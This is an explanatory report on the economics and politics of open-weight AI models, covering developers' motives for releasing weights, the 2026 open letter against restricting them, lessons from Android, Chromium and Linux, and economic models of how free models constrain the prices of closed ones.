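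Chinese start-ups have other reasons to release weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed protects a company only temporarily when the technology is changing so fast, and that the lasting asset is the team. He described open source as more cultural than commercial. He said engineers like to see others build on their work, so openness earns a company respect and helps it recruit.

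Openness also attracts foreign customers. An American company may hesitate to send its documents to a server in China, but it can run an open Chinese model on its own machines. Moonshot also gained attention that would have been very hard to buy. Replit, an American AI coding platform, tested Kimi K3 early, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini the model was "pretty exceptional" at design.

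Chinese state policy also favours openness. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 encourages open-source AI and suggests that universities give students credit for contributing to it. How much this matters to any one company is unclear. DeepSeek was releasing weights well before the plan, so official support more likely strengthened the practice than created it.

Most of these motives weaken as a company succeeds. A famous developer needs less publicity, and its investors will sooner or later want revenue. Moonshot already seems to be changing. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and posted the weights on 4 November, which gave it twelve days as the only seller. Its K3 licence also protects its sales by requiring large hosting companies to reach an agreement with it. Hosting is in effect Moonshot's complement to its models, and it is trying to limit the number of competing hosts.

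Outsiders can also see strategy where there was none. Nearly every large company has a product that a free model would help sell, so it is easy to find a motive. Spolsky admits that his account of Netscape is shaky, and thinks its managers more likely didn't understand the technology and went along with whatever their programmers proposed. The strategic explanation is more convincing when it also accounts for what companies hold back, as it does for Alibaba, Google and OpenAI.

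### Who signed the July letter

The signatories of the July 2026 open letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights give another indication of who expects to benefit from them. Forlini reports that the Trump administration was then considering a ban on Chinese open models, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones. The version of the letter that Nvidia published on 24 July had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Dell and IBM, which sell computing equipment, also signed, as did Perplexity and Replit, which build products on models. Several other signatories, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, release weights themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that these three led the market for closed models and would gain most from a crackdown.

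That division lasted about three days. By 27 July OpenAI and Google had both signed, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August. Microsoft's 3 August copy of the letter from Nvidia and others lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX among the signatories, but not Anthropic. Four of the five frontier developers whose computing capacity Epoch AI estimated had therefore signed, either themselves or through a parent company.

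The longer list still fits the complement explanation fairly well. It includes chip designers such as AMD and Intel, companies that rent out machines or host models, such as CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks AI, and many firms that buy AI, such as Uber and Zoom. But Oracle, which rents out a great deal of computing capacity and should gain from free models, isn't on the list. Amazon, which should gain even more, wasn't among the first 25.

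OpenAI had a less obvious commercial reason to sign, since a ban would have removed cheap competitors. Forlini suggests that the company was more worried about officials deciding which models anyone may offer. OpenAI had recently needed to work closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, and in June the administration had in effect forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over security concerns.

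By that logic, Anthropic had at least as much reason to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and according to Forlini he called such a ban protectionist and ineffective. But he rejected the letter's claims about safety. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where a dangerous virus might spread long before anyone could develop and distribute a vaccine. Anthropic asked instead for controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

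Limits on chips and distillation would also slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Anthropic therefore has a business reason to support them as well as its stated concerns, and its absence from the list doesn't show which mattered more. A signature is weak evidence in any case, because it doesn't commit a company to release anything, so OpenAI, Google and Amazon can oppose a ban and still keep their best models closed.

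### How the supply could shrink

Developers can stop releasing new weights, though they can't recall old ones. Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro as three months behind closed models. If all open releases stopped at that gap and closed models kept improving at the same pace, the best open model would be about 15 months behind a year later. Buyers would still have an alternative to closed models, but it would keep falling further behind.

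It seems unlikely that every developer will stop releasing weights, because their motives differ so much. Nvidia, for example, will want people to run models for as long as it sells chips. It is easier to imagine developers gradually becoming less open, by withholding their strongest models, as Alibaba does, or releasing them after a delay, as Moonshot did in October.

Licences can shrink the supply in a less visible way. In the example above, a free model and competing clouds bring the price down to 20. If the licence requires every cloud to pay the developer a fee of 30, the clouds have to charge 50. The buyer then gains 50 instead of 80, even though the weights can still be downloaded. Moonshot's licence for K3 and Meta's for Muse Spark Open both leave room for such fees, though competition from other open models limits how high they can go.

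Political decisions could be more abrupt. TechRadar quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as threatening sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese firms that distil American models covertly and on an industrial scale. Moonshot denied doing so. An Entity List designation would make it harder for a Chinese developer to buy American technology, because American companies need permission to export certain goods to listed foreign organisations. Sanctions could forbid Americans to deal with the developer at all. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

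These measures could restrict access without deleting any files, because most people reach a model as large as Kimi K3 through a host, and hosts must obey the law. Moonshot's licence adds to the risk, because sanctions that barred a large American host from signing an agreement with Moonshot would force that host to drop K3, even without a ban on the model itself.

The Chinese government could also cut off the supply of new models, and press reports have described Chinese limits on overseas access to the country's models. Such limits would not affect existing copies, but they could keep future models inside China. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba have different businesses, but one government decision could stop them all from publishing abroad.

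American buyers would then depend mainly on Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI for open models, along with smaller developers such as Mistral in France. The four American firms might release less if they no longer faced Chinese competition. Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open weights partly as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, so U.S. restrictions on foreign open models, which he opposes, would give Meta one less reason to give away its next model.

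## What did Android and Chromium show about open code with one dominant owner?

A company can publish its work and still control the market around it. Since 2008, Google has released the source code of its phone operating system, Android, and most of the code behind its Chrome browser, under the name Chromium. Anyone can copy and change the published code, but Google still dominates both markets. By contrast, no company controls Linux, the older free operating system on which Android runs.

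### How Google kept control of Android

Google bought Android's original developer in 2005. It publishes the code for each new version once it is finished, and others can use that code to build a separate operating system, called a fork. By 2018 about 80% of the world's smart mobile devices ran Android, according to *Antitrust* (2018), the European Commission's summary of its decision against Google. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, so it gained from cheap phones as long as they led people to its search engine.

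Android's published code covers a phone's basic features but not Google's own apps, the most important of which was the Play Store. More than 90% of the apps downloaded on Android devices came from the store. Manufacturers told the Commission that buyers expected a new phone to include it and couldn't lawfully install it themselves. To get the store, a manufacturer had to sign a contract that also required it to install Google Search and, from 2012, Chrome.

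It also had to promise not to sell any device running a fork that Google hadn't approved. A company with fifty phone models that sold one of them with such a fork would have lost the Play Store on the other forty-nine.

Google also shared advertising revenue with some large manufacturers and mobile networks if they installed no rival search engine on an agreed range of devices. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10 million phones and gets €2 from Google for each. A rival that wants to be on just 1 million of them has to make up the whole €20 million, or €20 per phone.

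Pre-installation was valuable because few people change what comes with a phone. In 2016 more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, Google's share was under 25%. Windows phone buyers may have differed from other buyers, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

Meanwhile, the open code became less useful without Google's additions. EPICENTER (2024), a network of European think tanks, describes how many apps rely on Google Play Services, a proprietary layer that handles things like location, messaging and in-app purchases. These apps may not work properly on a phone without that layer. Google did not dispute in court that the gap between this layer and the open code widened throughout the period the Commission examined.

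Google also cut features from Android's open-source apps. In *AOSP Application Updates* (Tenneti and Sillins, 2019), it announced that the music player would play only one file at a time, without playlists or search, and that calendar users could no longer create events. It explained that outside developers now offered better alternatives. That is a reasonable ground for dropping old code, but a company building a phone from the public code alone then had to write or find more software itself.

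Google also decides when outsiders see new code. It withheld the source of Android 3.0 until it released version 4, according to the GNU Project's *Android and Users' Freedom*. In 2026 it cut its regular code releases from four a year to two, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). Google said the change would simplify development and make the code more stable, and it still publishes security fixes every month. But outsiders now wait about three months longer for the code of every second quarterly update.

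Android still spread power in one part of the industry. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, pointed out that Android's terms were far more flexible than Apple's and let many manufacturers and app developers build on it. Hundreds of companies could sell a modern phone without writing an operating system. But Android had more than 95% of the market outside China for operating systems that manufacturers could license, and that share alone gives an HHI above 9,000.

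### What the courts changed

The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018, five years after the first complaint, and Google appealed twice. The Commission said it objected only to the contracts, not to the open-source model.

| | Commission, 2018 | General Court, 2022 | Court of Justice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying Search and Chrome to the Play Store | Illegal | Upheld | Upheld |
| Ban on selling unapproved forks | Illegal | Upheld | Upheld |
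| Payments for exclusive installation across a range of devices | Illegal | Annulled | Annulment stands |
| Fine | €4.343 billion | €4.125 billion | €4.125 billion |

The General Court overturned the payments finding because the Commission made errors when it tested whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Google's offer, and wrongly denied Google a hearing on that test. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission’s decision* (2022) also reports that the judges agreed Android's open licence did not put Google under enough competitive pressure to offset its dominance, a finding that bears directly on open weights.

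Google had argued that it needed the ban on forks to keep Android phones compatible with one another. The judges accepted that it could set standards for phones carrying its apps, but not for phones without them. Google also complained that others would profit from its technology without paying. The General Court answered that this was a consequence of Google's choice to publish the code, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026). Google lost its final appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

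In the United States, Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple over the App Store and Google over the Play Store. Apple, whose system is closed, won on nearly every count in 2021. Google lost before a jury in December 2023, even though Android had always let people install apps from elsewhere. It lost partly because this openness meant it had to make deals with manufacturers and developers to keep them from distributing apps outside the Play Store, and those deals became evidence.

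In October 2024 Judge James Donato barred Google from paying companies to favour the Play Store over rivals. He also ordered it to let developers use other payment systems, to carry rival app stores inside its own, and to give those stores access to its catalogue of apps, each for a limited period. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. That November Google and Epic Games, the plaintiff, proposed different terms, under which Google would cut its fees and make approved rival stores easier to install from the web.

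The order to share the catalogue is the part most relevant to open weights. Donato evidently thought that permission to open a rival store would help little while Google's store had nearly all the apps. A new store needs apps to attract users and users to attract apps, and open code doesn't provide either of them.

### Amazon and Huawei with only the code

Amazon had about as good a chance as anyone of succeeding with a fork of Android. It was rich, already sold films, books and music, and had its own app store. It used Android's code to build Fire OS for its tablets, television devices and, in 2014, a phone that it abandoned about a year later.

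Six of the largest phone manufacturers refused to make devices with Fire OS, telling Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Google argued in court that Fire OS had failed for other reasons, including the lack of the Play Store. The judges accepted that there could be other causes, but said these weren't independent of Google's policy.

Fire OS did find a market in tablets, which Amazon sold at or near cost. But in October 2026 Amazon introduced tablets that run Google's Android and include the Play Store. According to KSL's *Amazon launches first Android tablets, raising prices and incorporating Alexa*, this followed years of complaints from customers and from developers, who disliked making a third version of their apps in addition to the Google and Apple versions. The switch is better evidence of the fork's weakness than Amazon's share of the tablet market,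 which had dropped from 8% to 1.9% in a year. A fall that fast can't be due mainly to a fork that was by then well over a decade old, and a shortage of memory chips was hurting tablet sales generally.

On televisions, Amazon has done much better. Most people want only a few streaming apps there, and Amazon can persuade a few companies to supply them. Amazon's developer guide lists sets from Panasonic, JVC and Xiaomi that run Fire OS. Amazon has also begun to move away from Android's code, announcing Vega, its own system based on Linux components, in September 2025. *VLC for Vega OS* explains that Android apps don't run on Vega, so developers have to rebuild them (Kempf, 2026).

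Huawei had to sell new phones without Google's apps after May 2019, when the US government restricted American companies from supplying it and Google could no longer license the apps to it. Huawei could still use Android's public code, and did. Phones in mainland China had long come without Google's services, so buyers there lost nothing, but Huawei's sales abroad collapsed. The missing apps explain only part of the decline, because further American rules cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips from 2020. However, its first phones without the apps were already struggling in Europe before those rules took effect.

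Huawei then spent about five years replacing Android altogether. Its HarmonyOS stopped running Android apps with version 5 in 2024. By November 2026, according to company figures, more than 100 million devices ran version 5 or later, and over 460,000 apps and services were available (Liu and Zhang, *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices*, in the state-run *Global Times*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, HarmonyOS had 22% of smartphone sales in mainland China, Apple's iOS 18% and Android 60%, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (金融界, *Counterpoint Research报告显示，2026年三季度鸿蒙在中国大陆智能手机销量份额22%，领先iOS*, 2026).

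Huawei showed that a company could leave Google, but it had a huge home market without Google's services and a government that wanted it to succeed. The open code alone was enough for phones in China and for televisions everywhere, because those buyers didn't need what Google had kept back.

### Chromium and the cost of disagreeing

Chromium comes with fewer conditions than Android. Microsoft Edge, Opera, Brave, Vivaldi and Samsung's browser all use it, and their makers didn't have to sign anything like Android's agreements on forks. Microsoft gave up its own browser engine, the part that turns a web page's code into what people see, and released a Chromium version of Edge in January 2020. Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko are the only other widely used engines.

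Anyone can propose a change to Chromium, but designated reviewers have to approve it, and new features for websites need the consent of a small group of senior engineers, most of them Google employees. Google said in January 2025 that it had made about 94% of the previous year's contributions. Google's large role is partly a burden, because it pays for work that its rivals use. It also means that a browser company that dislikes a decision has to maintain its own alternative.

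Google, Chromium's dominant owner, changed how ad blockers work through Manifest V3, a set of rules for browser extensions. Under the old rules, an ad blocker could inspect each request a page made and decide whether to block it. Under the new ones, it gives the browser a list of filters in advance, and the browser does the blocking. Google said this would improve privacy, security and speed, since extensions would no longer see all of a user's traffic. Critics noted that a company that depends on advertising was weakening ad blockers, which can be true even if the change had the benefits Google described.

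Chrome phased out the old extensions during 2024 and 2025, including the original version of the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin. Edge planned to follow. Brave promised to keep a few of them working, and could also rely on its own built-in blocker. But as Google removes the old functions from Chromium, Brave has to restore them and keep them working with each new version. In September 2026, Google began releasing a new version every two weeks. Most Chromium browsers also send users to Google's extension store, which no longer offers the old kind.

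Any one of these companies could in principle stop following Google and develop the code separately. Google did this in 2013, when it split its browser engine from Apple's WebKit. Apple had developed WebKit from a volunteer project's code. A fork can therefore overtake the original project, but both of these forks had a very large company behind them.

In August 2025 the AI company Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for Chrome, although it could already use Chromium for free and had just built its own browser on it. The offer was mainly for Chrome's users and a brand they already knew, so the bid gives an unusually clear measure of what open code leaves out.

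The offer came while Judge Amit Mehta was deciding what to do about Google's monopoly in search. He had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained it by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make Google the default. The Department of Justice asked him to make Google sell Chrome. He refused in September 2025, reasoning that Google hadn't used its ownership of Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The ban covers the Gemini app as well as Search and Chrome, so it already applies to AI. Both sides appealed.

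### Why nobody took over Linux

Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, still has the final say over what enters the kernel, the core of the system. But he doesn't sell phones, advertising or cloud computing, and companies that compete with one another pay most of the people who write the code. Intel, the largest corporate contributor in the Linux Foundation's 2017 count, made about 13% of the changes, so the others could have carried on without it.

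Linux's licence helps too. Android's main licence lets a company modify the code and keep its changes secret, but anyone who distributes a modified Linux kernel has to publish the changes under the same terms. Thousands of people and companies own the copyright in their contributions to the kernel, so nobody could realistically get them all to agree to a more restrictive licence.

Companies have tried to gain some control over products built on Linux. Red Hat sells a tested and supported version to businesses, and in 2023 it stopped posting the complete source code publicly, which made it harder for others to offer free copies. Oracle, SUSE and a smaller company, CIQ, had the skills and a commercial reason to respond, and within weeks they pooled their work on a compatible alternative.

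Every Android phone contains a Linux kernel, yet Google still controls Android. An open component gives its users freedom only over that component. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run the Linux kernel in their data centres, and they have made fortunes renting out machines without paying a licence fee for it.

### How far the precedents apply to weights

Google couldn't recall Android's code from Huawei, just as nobody can recall weights after release, but Huawei lost the services around the code. A permanent copy protects whoever holds it only to the extent that the copy is useful by itself. Weights are much more useful by themselves than Android's code. Kimi K3 can answer a question without a server at Moonshot, and two competent hosts running the same file should get much the same results.

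Models also lack the network effect that protected the Play Store, where apps attracted users and users attracted more apps. A new phone operating system is nearly useless until it has apps, whereas a new model takes instructions in ordinary English and can immediately do most of what people used the last one for. Developers may have to rewrite some instructions and repeat their tests, but they don't have to wait for millions of other people to switch. That is probably why DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Meta can all offer comparable open models, while phone manufacturers outside China had only one serious operating system to license. This seems to be the strongest reason to expect a better outcome than Android's.

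Open weights are less useful than source code for making the next version. Amazon had Android's source code and could change any line of it for years, as Brave can with Chromium. A company with the weights of Kimi K3 can fine-tune the model but can't produce Kimi K4. Moonshot's twelve-day delay in releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro was short compared with Google's new schedule for Android code, but future delays could be longer.

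However, a company that fine-tunes models can keep its training examples and use them on a different developer's model next time, whereas Brave's modifications fit only Chromium. So users of open weights depend heavily on someone releasing a better model, but not necessarily on the same company. They would lose that protection if only one strong open developer were left.

Licences could come to resemble Google's contracts. Moonshot already requires large hosts to sign an agreement, which gives it a chance to set conditions. The published terms for K3 don't forbid hosts to offer rival or modified models, but a developer could privately ask for such a ban, perhaps in return for early access to its next release. Google could insist on its conditions because manufacturers couldn't get the Play Store anywhere else, but hosts would have little reason to accept a ban while equally good models were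 available on easier terms.

An open-weight developer would need an equivalent of the Play Store, most likely the software around the model. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using other programs, needs tools, stored records of earlier work, and permission to enter a company's systems. A developer could publish the weights but train the model to work best with the developer's closed agent software. The downloaded file would still run, just as Android ran on Huawei's phones, but customers who had built their work around the agent would find it hard to leave. Hosting could also make it hard to leave if the developer's own service got features that never reached the public file.

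Google, Microsoft and Apple are better placed to do this than any of the Chinese start-ups because they have phones and office programs. They could even do it with somebody else's open model.

European authorities might now find such conduct easier to challenge. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect the July judgment to lower the standard for proving that a dominant company shut out its rivals. But the authorities would first have to show that the company is dominant, which could be difficult in a market where a leading model often keeps its place for only a few months. And the Android case took thirteen years from the first complaint to the final ruling.

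## What does economic theory predict when a free model competes with a paid one?

Open weights, unlike Android's public code, are useful without their developer's other products, so they give closed vendors' customers a real alternative. The theory of how far this limits the closed vendor's price is fairly simple. Predictions about whether the free model will eventually replace the paid one, and whether anyone will keep paying for better models, depend much more on the assumptions.

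### The price ceiling

Suppose a closed model is worth $12 to a company for some job, an open model is worth $8, and hosts charge $1 to run the open one. The open model leaves the company $7 ahead, so it will buy the closed model only if the price is $5 or less, which leaves it at least as well off. Without the open model, the closed model's vendor could charge up to $12.

A switching cost gives the vendor more room, so the general rule is:

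*highest closed price = open price + extra value of the closed model + switching cost*

If the open model improves until it is worth 11, the gap in value shrinks to 1 and the ceiling falls to 2. A switching cost of 3 would raise the ceiling back to 5.

The open price includes any licence fee. If an open-weight developer charged every host a fee of 1, hosts would charge 2, and the ceiling in the first example would rise from 5 to 6. Closed vendors therefore gain from licences like Moonshot's, although they don't collect the fees.

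How much more a closed model is worth than an open one depends on the job. The difference may be large for finding a fault in a large program and zero for sorting customer emails. As open models improve, the most that vendors can charge for a closed model should fall close to the price of an open one for one kind of job after another, while staying high for the hardest work. This gives vendors a reason to sell several models at different prices.

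Switching costs differ between customers. A newcomer has none, but a company that already uses an open model would have to pay to move to the closed one, which lowers the maximum price the closed vendor can charge it. A vendor that can tell its customers apart will offer discounts to newcomers and charge its existing customers more.

The formula gives only a maximum price. Other closed vendors may already have pushed the price below it, in which case the open model has no further effect. If the closed vendor's model costs 3 to run and the maximum is 2, the vendor can't profitably sell it for that job.

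### Linux against Windows

The ceiling takes the difference in quality as given, but the quality of software can depend on how many people use it. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models this effect in the competition between Windows and Linux. In each period, new buyers either pay for Windows or take Linux for free. Both systems become more valuable as they gain users, because users report faults and software companies write more programs for a popular system. Windows starts out better, but Linux gains more from each additional user, partly because its users can correct the code themselves.

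A simple example that leaves out this growth shows how a free product can eliminate most of a paid product's profit without reducing its sales. Suppose the keenest buyer values Windows at 12 and Linux at 8, both values fall steadily to zero for the least interested buyer, and extra copies cost nothing to make. Without a rival, Microsoft would charge 6, and half the buyers would pay. When Linux is available, even the keenest buyer will pay no more than 4 for Windows, so Microsoft charges 2. Half the buyers still choose Windows, and the others now use Linux instead of nothing. Averaged over all buyers, Microsoft's profit falls from 3 to 1, and the buyers' gain rises from 1.5 to 4.5.

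When the model includes growth again, Linux overtakes Windows if Microsoft thinks only about current profit, because Linux gets half the new users and learns faster from them. But a far-sighted Microsoft charges less, which keeps enough users away from Linux that Windows can stay ahead permanently, however fast Linux learns.

This result depends on past users continuing to matter. If their influence fades at a rate of 20% a year, the accumulated user base can never exceed five years' worth of buyers, or one year's worth if the rate is 100%. If Windows needs a larger base than this limit to remain the better product, Linux displaces it even when Microsoft charges nothing.

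The cost of developing new versions also makes it more likely that Microsoft has to give up. A group of buyers, such as government offices, that would have bought Windows but has committed to Linux has the same effect if the group is large enough or Linux improves fast enough with use. In a sample of 22 countries, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat found that Linux did better against Windows where government bodies promoted open source, but the sample is too small to show that the promotion was the cause.

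AI differs from this economic model in ways that help both the free and the paid product. A leading AI model usually keeps its place for only a few months, so existing users probably matter less than they did for Windows, which favours the free product. But open-weight developers lack Linux's learning advantage, because they see less of how people use their models than closed vendors do, and nobody can correct weights line by line.

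Closed vendors can also gain users by offering free access. In the Linux model, even piracy helps Windows, because some people with illegal copies would otherwise have used Linux. Free accounts presumably help ChatGPT and Gemini in a similar way.

Buyers' expectations matter too. Someone who plans to use an operating system for years will pay more for Windows if they expect its lead to last, which gave Microsoft a reason to spread doubt about Linux's future. AI buyers arguably have more reason to doubt the future of open models, since an open-weight developer can keep its next model closed.

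### A free platform with paid applications

An operating system has limited use without applications, and application makers also want a profit. In *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms* (2006), Economides and Katsamakas studied the prices of the platform and its applications together. The owner of a proprietary platform charges users and can also charge application makers a fee or pay them a subsidy. An open platform is free to both, but users may have to put effort into installing and learning it.

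The simplest case has one platform and one application, each useless without the other. Suppose production costs nothing, and people would buy 12 units if both were free and one fewer for each $1 added to the combined price.

| Who supplies the platform | Platform price | Application price | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate company | 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| The application's maker | 6 for both | 6 for both | 6 | 36 |
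| Nobody, it is free | 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

When separate companies sell a platform and its applications, both would earn more if both charged less, but each ignores how its price reduces the other's sales. A free platform removes one of the two margins. Users then pay 6 instead of 8, and the application maker's profit rises from 16 to 36. Higher profits attract more application makers, so Economides and Katsamakas expect a greater variety of applications on an open platform.

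The paper nevertheless concludes that a proprietary system will most likely beat an open one in direct competition, even if the open one is no trouble to adopt. This depends on the assumption that Windows would attract more users than Linux if both were free, because Windows had more programs. If demand at zero prices is equal, an integrated company like Microsoft, which sells both Windows and Office, wins only because the open platform is harder to adopt. A platform owner that relies on separate application makers is in a weaker position. If the two systems barely compete and the open one is no trouble to adopt, the open one sells more once its demand at zero prices exceeds two-thirds of its rival's. That threshold is even lower if the systems are closer substitutes.

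When OpenAI sells ChatGPT, it resembles the integrated company because it makes both the model and the application. A start-up that builds on an open-weight model gets its "platform" for little more than the running cost. Neither pays a second margin, so under this theory the closed product wins only if people prefer it or find it easier to adopt. A start-up that builds on a closed model does pay a second margin, so it has the most to gain from switching to an open one.

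### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

In both of these economic models, a customer can use the product immediately. But a company building an AI application first has to adapt an AI model to its work, and what it learns in doing so may tie it to that model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) centres on this process.

The economic model has two developers and one customer, a deployer that adapts an AI model and sells the resulting application to the public. In the first period, only the incumbent developer has an AI model to offer. It chooses a high or a low fee and decides how open to be. Openness here means anything that makes an AI model easier to adapt, such as published weights, documentation, tools and permissive terms. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the AI model, and more effort leads to more use.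 In the second period, an entrant offers another AI model at the low fee, and the deployer stays with the incumbent or leaves.

Two kinds of knowledge influence that choice. The deployer has learned how to work with the incumbent's model, and this makes staying cheaper. But whatever the incumbent published also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model. If both developers charge the low fee and are equally open in the second period, the deployer stays when

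*strength of learning × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period.*

A lower fee increases use, which increases the left side without changing the right side. Greater openness increases both sides, but the right side increases faster within the range that Xu and colleagues study. The incumbent therefore has three strategies worth considering.

With *Harvest*, the incumbent charges the high fee and is completely open, which brings in as much money as possible in the first period, and it accepts that the deployer will leave. With *Defend*, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays. With *Dominate*, it charges the low fee. The deployer then uses the model so much, and learns so much about it, that the incumbent can be fairly open without losing the deployer.

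The results below come from putting the paper's illustrative values into its formulas. Welfare is the three companies' combined profits plus the public's gain from the application.

| Strategy | Strength of learning | First fee | Openness (at most 1.5) | Use, period 1 | Use, period 2 | Incumbent's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 154 |
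| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 56 |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 159 |

With these values, the incumbent switches from Harvest to Defend when the strength of learning passes 0.192, and from Defend to Dominate when it passes 0.237. So as learning becomes more important, openness drops sharply and then recovers. Defend is by far the worst outcome for everyone else. At a learning strength of 0.20, Harvest would give the incumbent 7.8 and produce total welfare of 154. By restricting openness instead, the incumbent gains about 0.1 and reduces total welfare by almost two-thirds.

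### The openness trap

Suppose a law requires the incumbent to be completely open. An incumbent that has chosen Harvest is already open. One that has chosen Defend has to stop restricting openness, and welfare rises. The requirement can do harm if the incumbent has chosen Dominate, because it was charging a low fee to build up the deployer's experience and keep the deployer as a customer. With full openness it will lose the deployer anyway, so it has no reason to keep the fee low.

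At a learning strength of 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Use in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1, although the model is slightly easier to adapt. In the second period the deployer moves to the entrant, and use rises from 13.6 to 14.1. Welfare is 13 lower in the first period and about 8 higher in the second. Xu and colleagues call this kind of net loss an openness trap.

With the same values, the trap occurs only in a narrow range. A requirement to be open lowers welfare only if the strength of learning is above roughly 0.257, and the analysis covers values only up to 0.267. Even at the top of that range the loss is less than 9%, whereas for a firm using Defend at 0.20, the requirement would remove a restriction that holds welfare to about a third of what it could be. These values are illustrations, not estimates, so they can't show how common the trap would be in practice. But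 in the same model, the requirement can help a great deal under one strategy and do moderate harm under another.

The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with the entrant's model. The deployer is then harder for the incumbent to keep, so the incumbent may never choose the low fee that the law would otherwise eliminate. With the same illustrative values, the trap disappears once the coefficient for experience that carries over reaches only about 0.005, compared with 0.26 for experience with the incumbent's own model in the example above. Xu and colleagues warn against reading these coefficients as shares of knowledge.

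Some experience surely carries over, such as a company's test cases and training examples, but not perfectly. Xu and colleagues cite research in which rewording an instruction while keeping its meaning changed which model did best, and fine-tuned additions to a model worked less well after the developer updated the model.

The result changes again if the entrant has to pay to enter the market. The incumbent may then be just closed enough to make entry unprofitable and charge the high fee in the second period as well, a strategy Xu and colleagues call *Exclude*. In their illustration, requiring the incumbent to be open lets the entrant in and raises welfare even after subtracting the cost of entry.

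The trap probably matters least for open weights themselves, because the economic model leaves out customers who run the weights on their own machines and hosts that compete with the developer. If a law forced the incumbent to publish its weights under a permissive licence, any host could sell the same AI model for little more than the cost of running it, and the incumbent could hardly raise its fee to 2.5. The trap is a more serious objection to rules that make a developer publish documentation and tools while it remains the only seller of its AI model.

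A subsidy can backfire in a similar way. If the government pays part of the deployer's bill, a developer that was using Dominate may switch to Defend, become less open and raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so the deployer pays more than before.

The legal definition of open source can also affect what developers release. Xu and colleagues describe an economic model by Qiu and co-authors (2025) in which a regulator's definition and penalties affect how a general-purpose developer releases its model and how much effort a specialist puts into fine-tuning it. If a law favours open models, developers have a reason to release only what the definition requires. A definition that requires only weights would therefore do little to get training data published.

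### Knowledge and scarce assets

Xu and colleagues mostly assume that a capable entrant will turn up. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) examines what would allow one to enter, using two ideas from the economics of innovation. *Appropriability* is a firm's ability to keep control of the knowledge its innovations produce. *Complementary assets* are the specialised infrastructure and skills that an entrant also needs and that established firms can ration.

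Open weights reduce appropriability but don't change who owns most of the complementary assets, so the owners of those assets would probably collect the profits. Azoulay and colleagues expect a market with few firms, which MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* attributes to tight control over infrastructure and capabilities. Azoulay and colleagues suggest dividing up these assets or making them easier to share.

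They also thought that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness to compete with the other giants. This described Meta well in 2024. It has held up less well since, because Meta has gone back and forth on openness, and much smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have released some of the strongest open models. But these companies depend on Chinese or rented computing capacity, so their success doesn't contradict the argument about scarce assets.

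This part of the theory is still new. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) lists work by Leisten (2025) and Habibi (2025) among the few formal models of why companies produce open models and how open models affect the market.

### Do free rivals discourage investment?

A closed vendor with a free rival can charge extra only while its model is better, and only for the difference in quality. The exception is what customers will pay to avoid switching. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $20 billion a year above its running costs until an open model catches up, and nothing after that. A 93-day lead, the gap Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, would bring in $5.1 billion, barely covering the development cost. A 30-day lead would bring in $1.6 billion.

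Supporters of open weights reply that competition forces closed developers to keep improving, but the price ceiling only partly supports this. Suppose a vendor without rivals has a model worth 12. If it develops one worth 16, it can charge 4 more indefinitely. If an open model worth 12 then becomes available, the vendor can charge only 1 for the old model but 5 for the new one. The improvement is still worth 4, but only until the open model catches up again. Competition does put pressure on the vendor, because its margin vanishes if it stops improving its model, but it also reduces the reward for each improvement. Free rivals would therefore speed up research only through some other effect. For example, a monopolist might be lazy without competition, or outsiders might use the open model to make their own discoveries.

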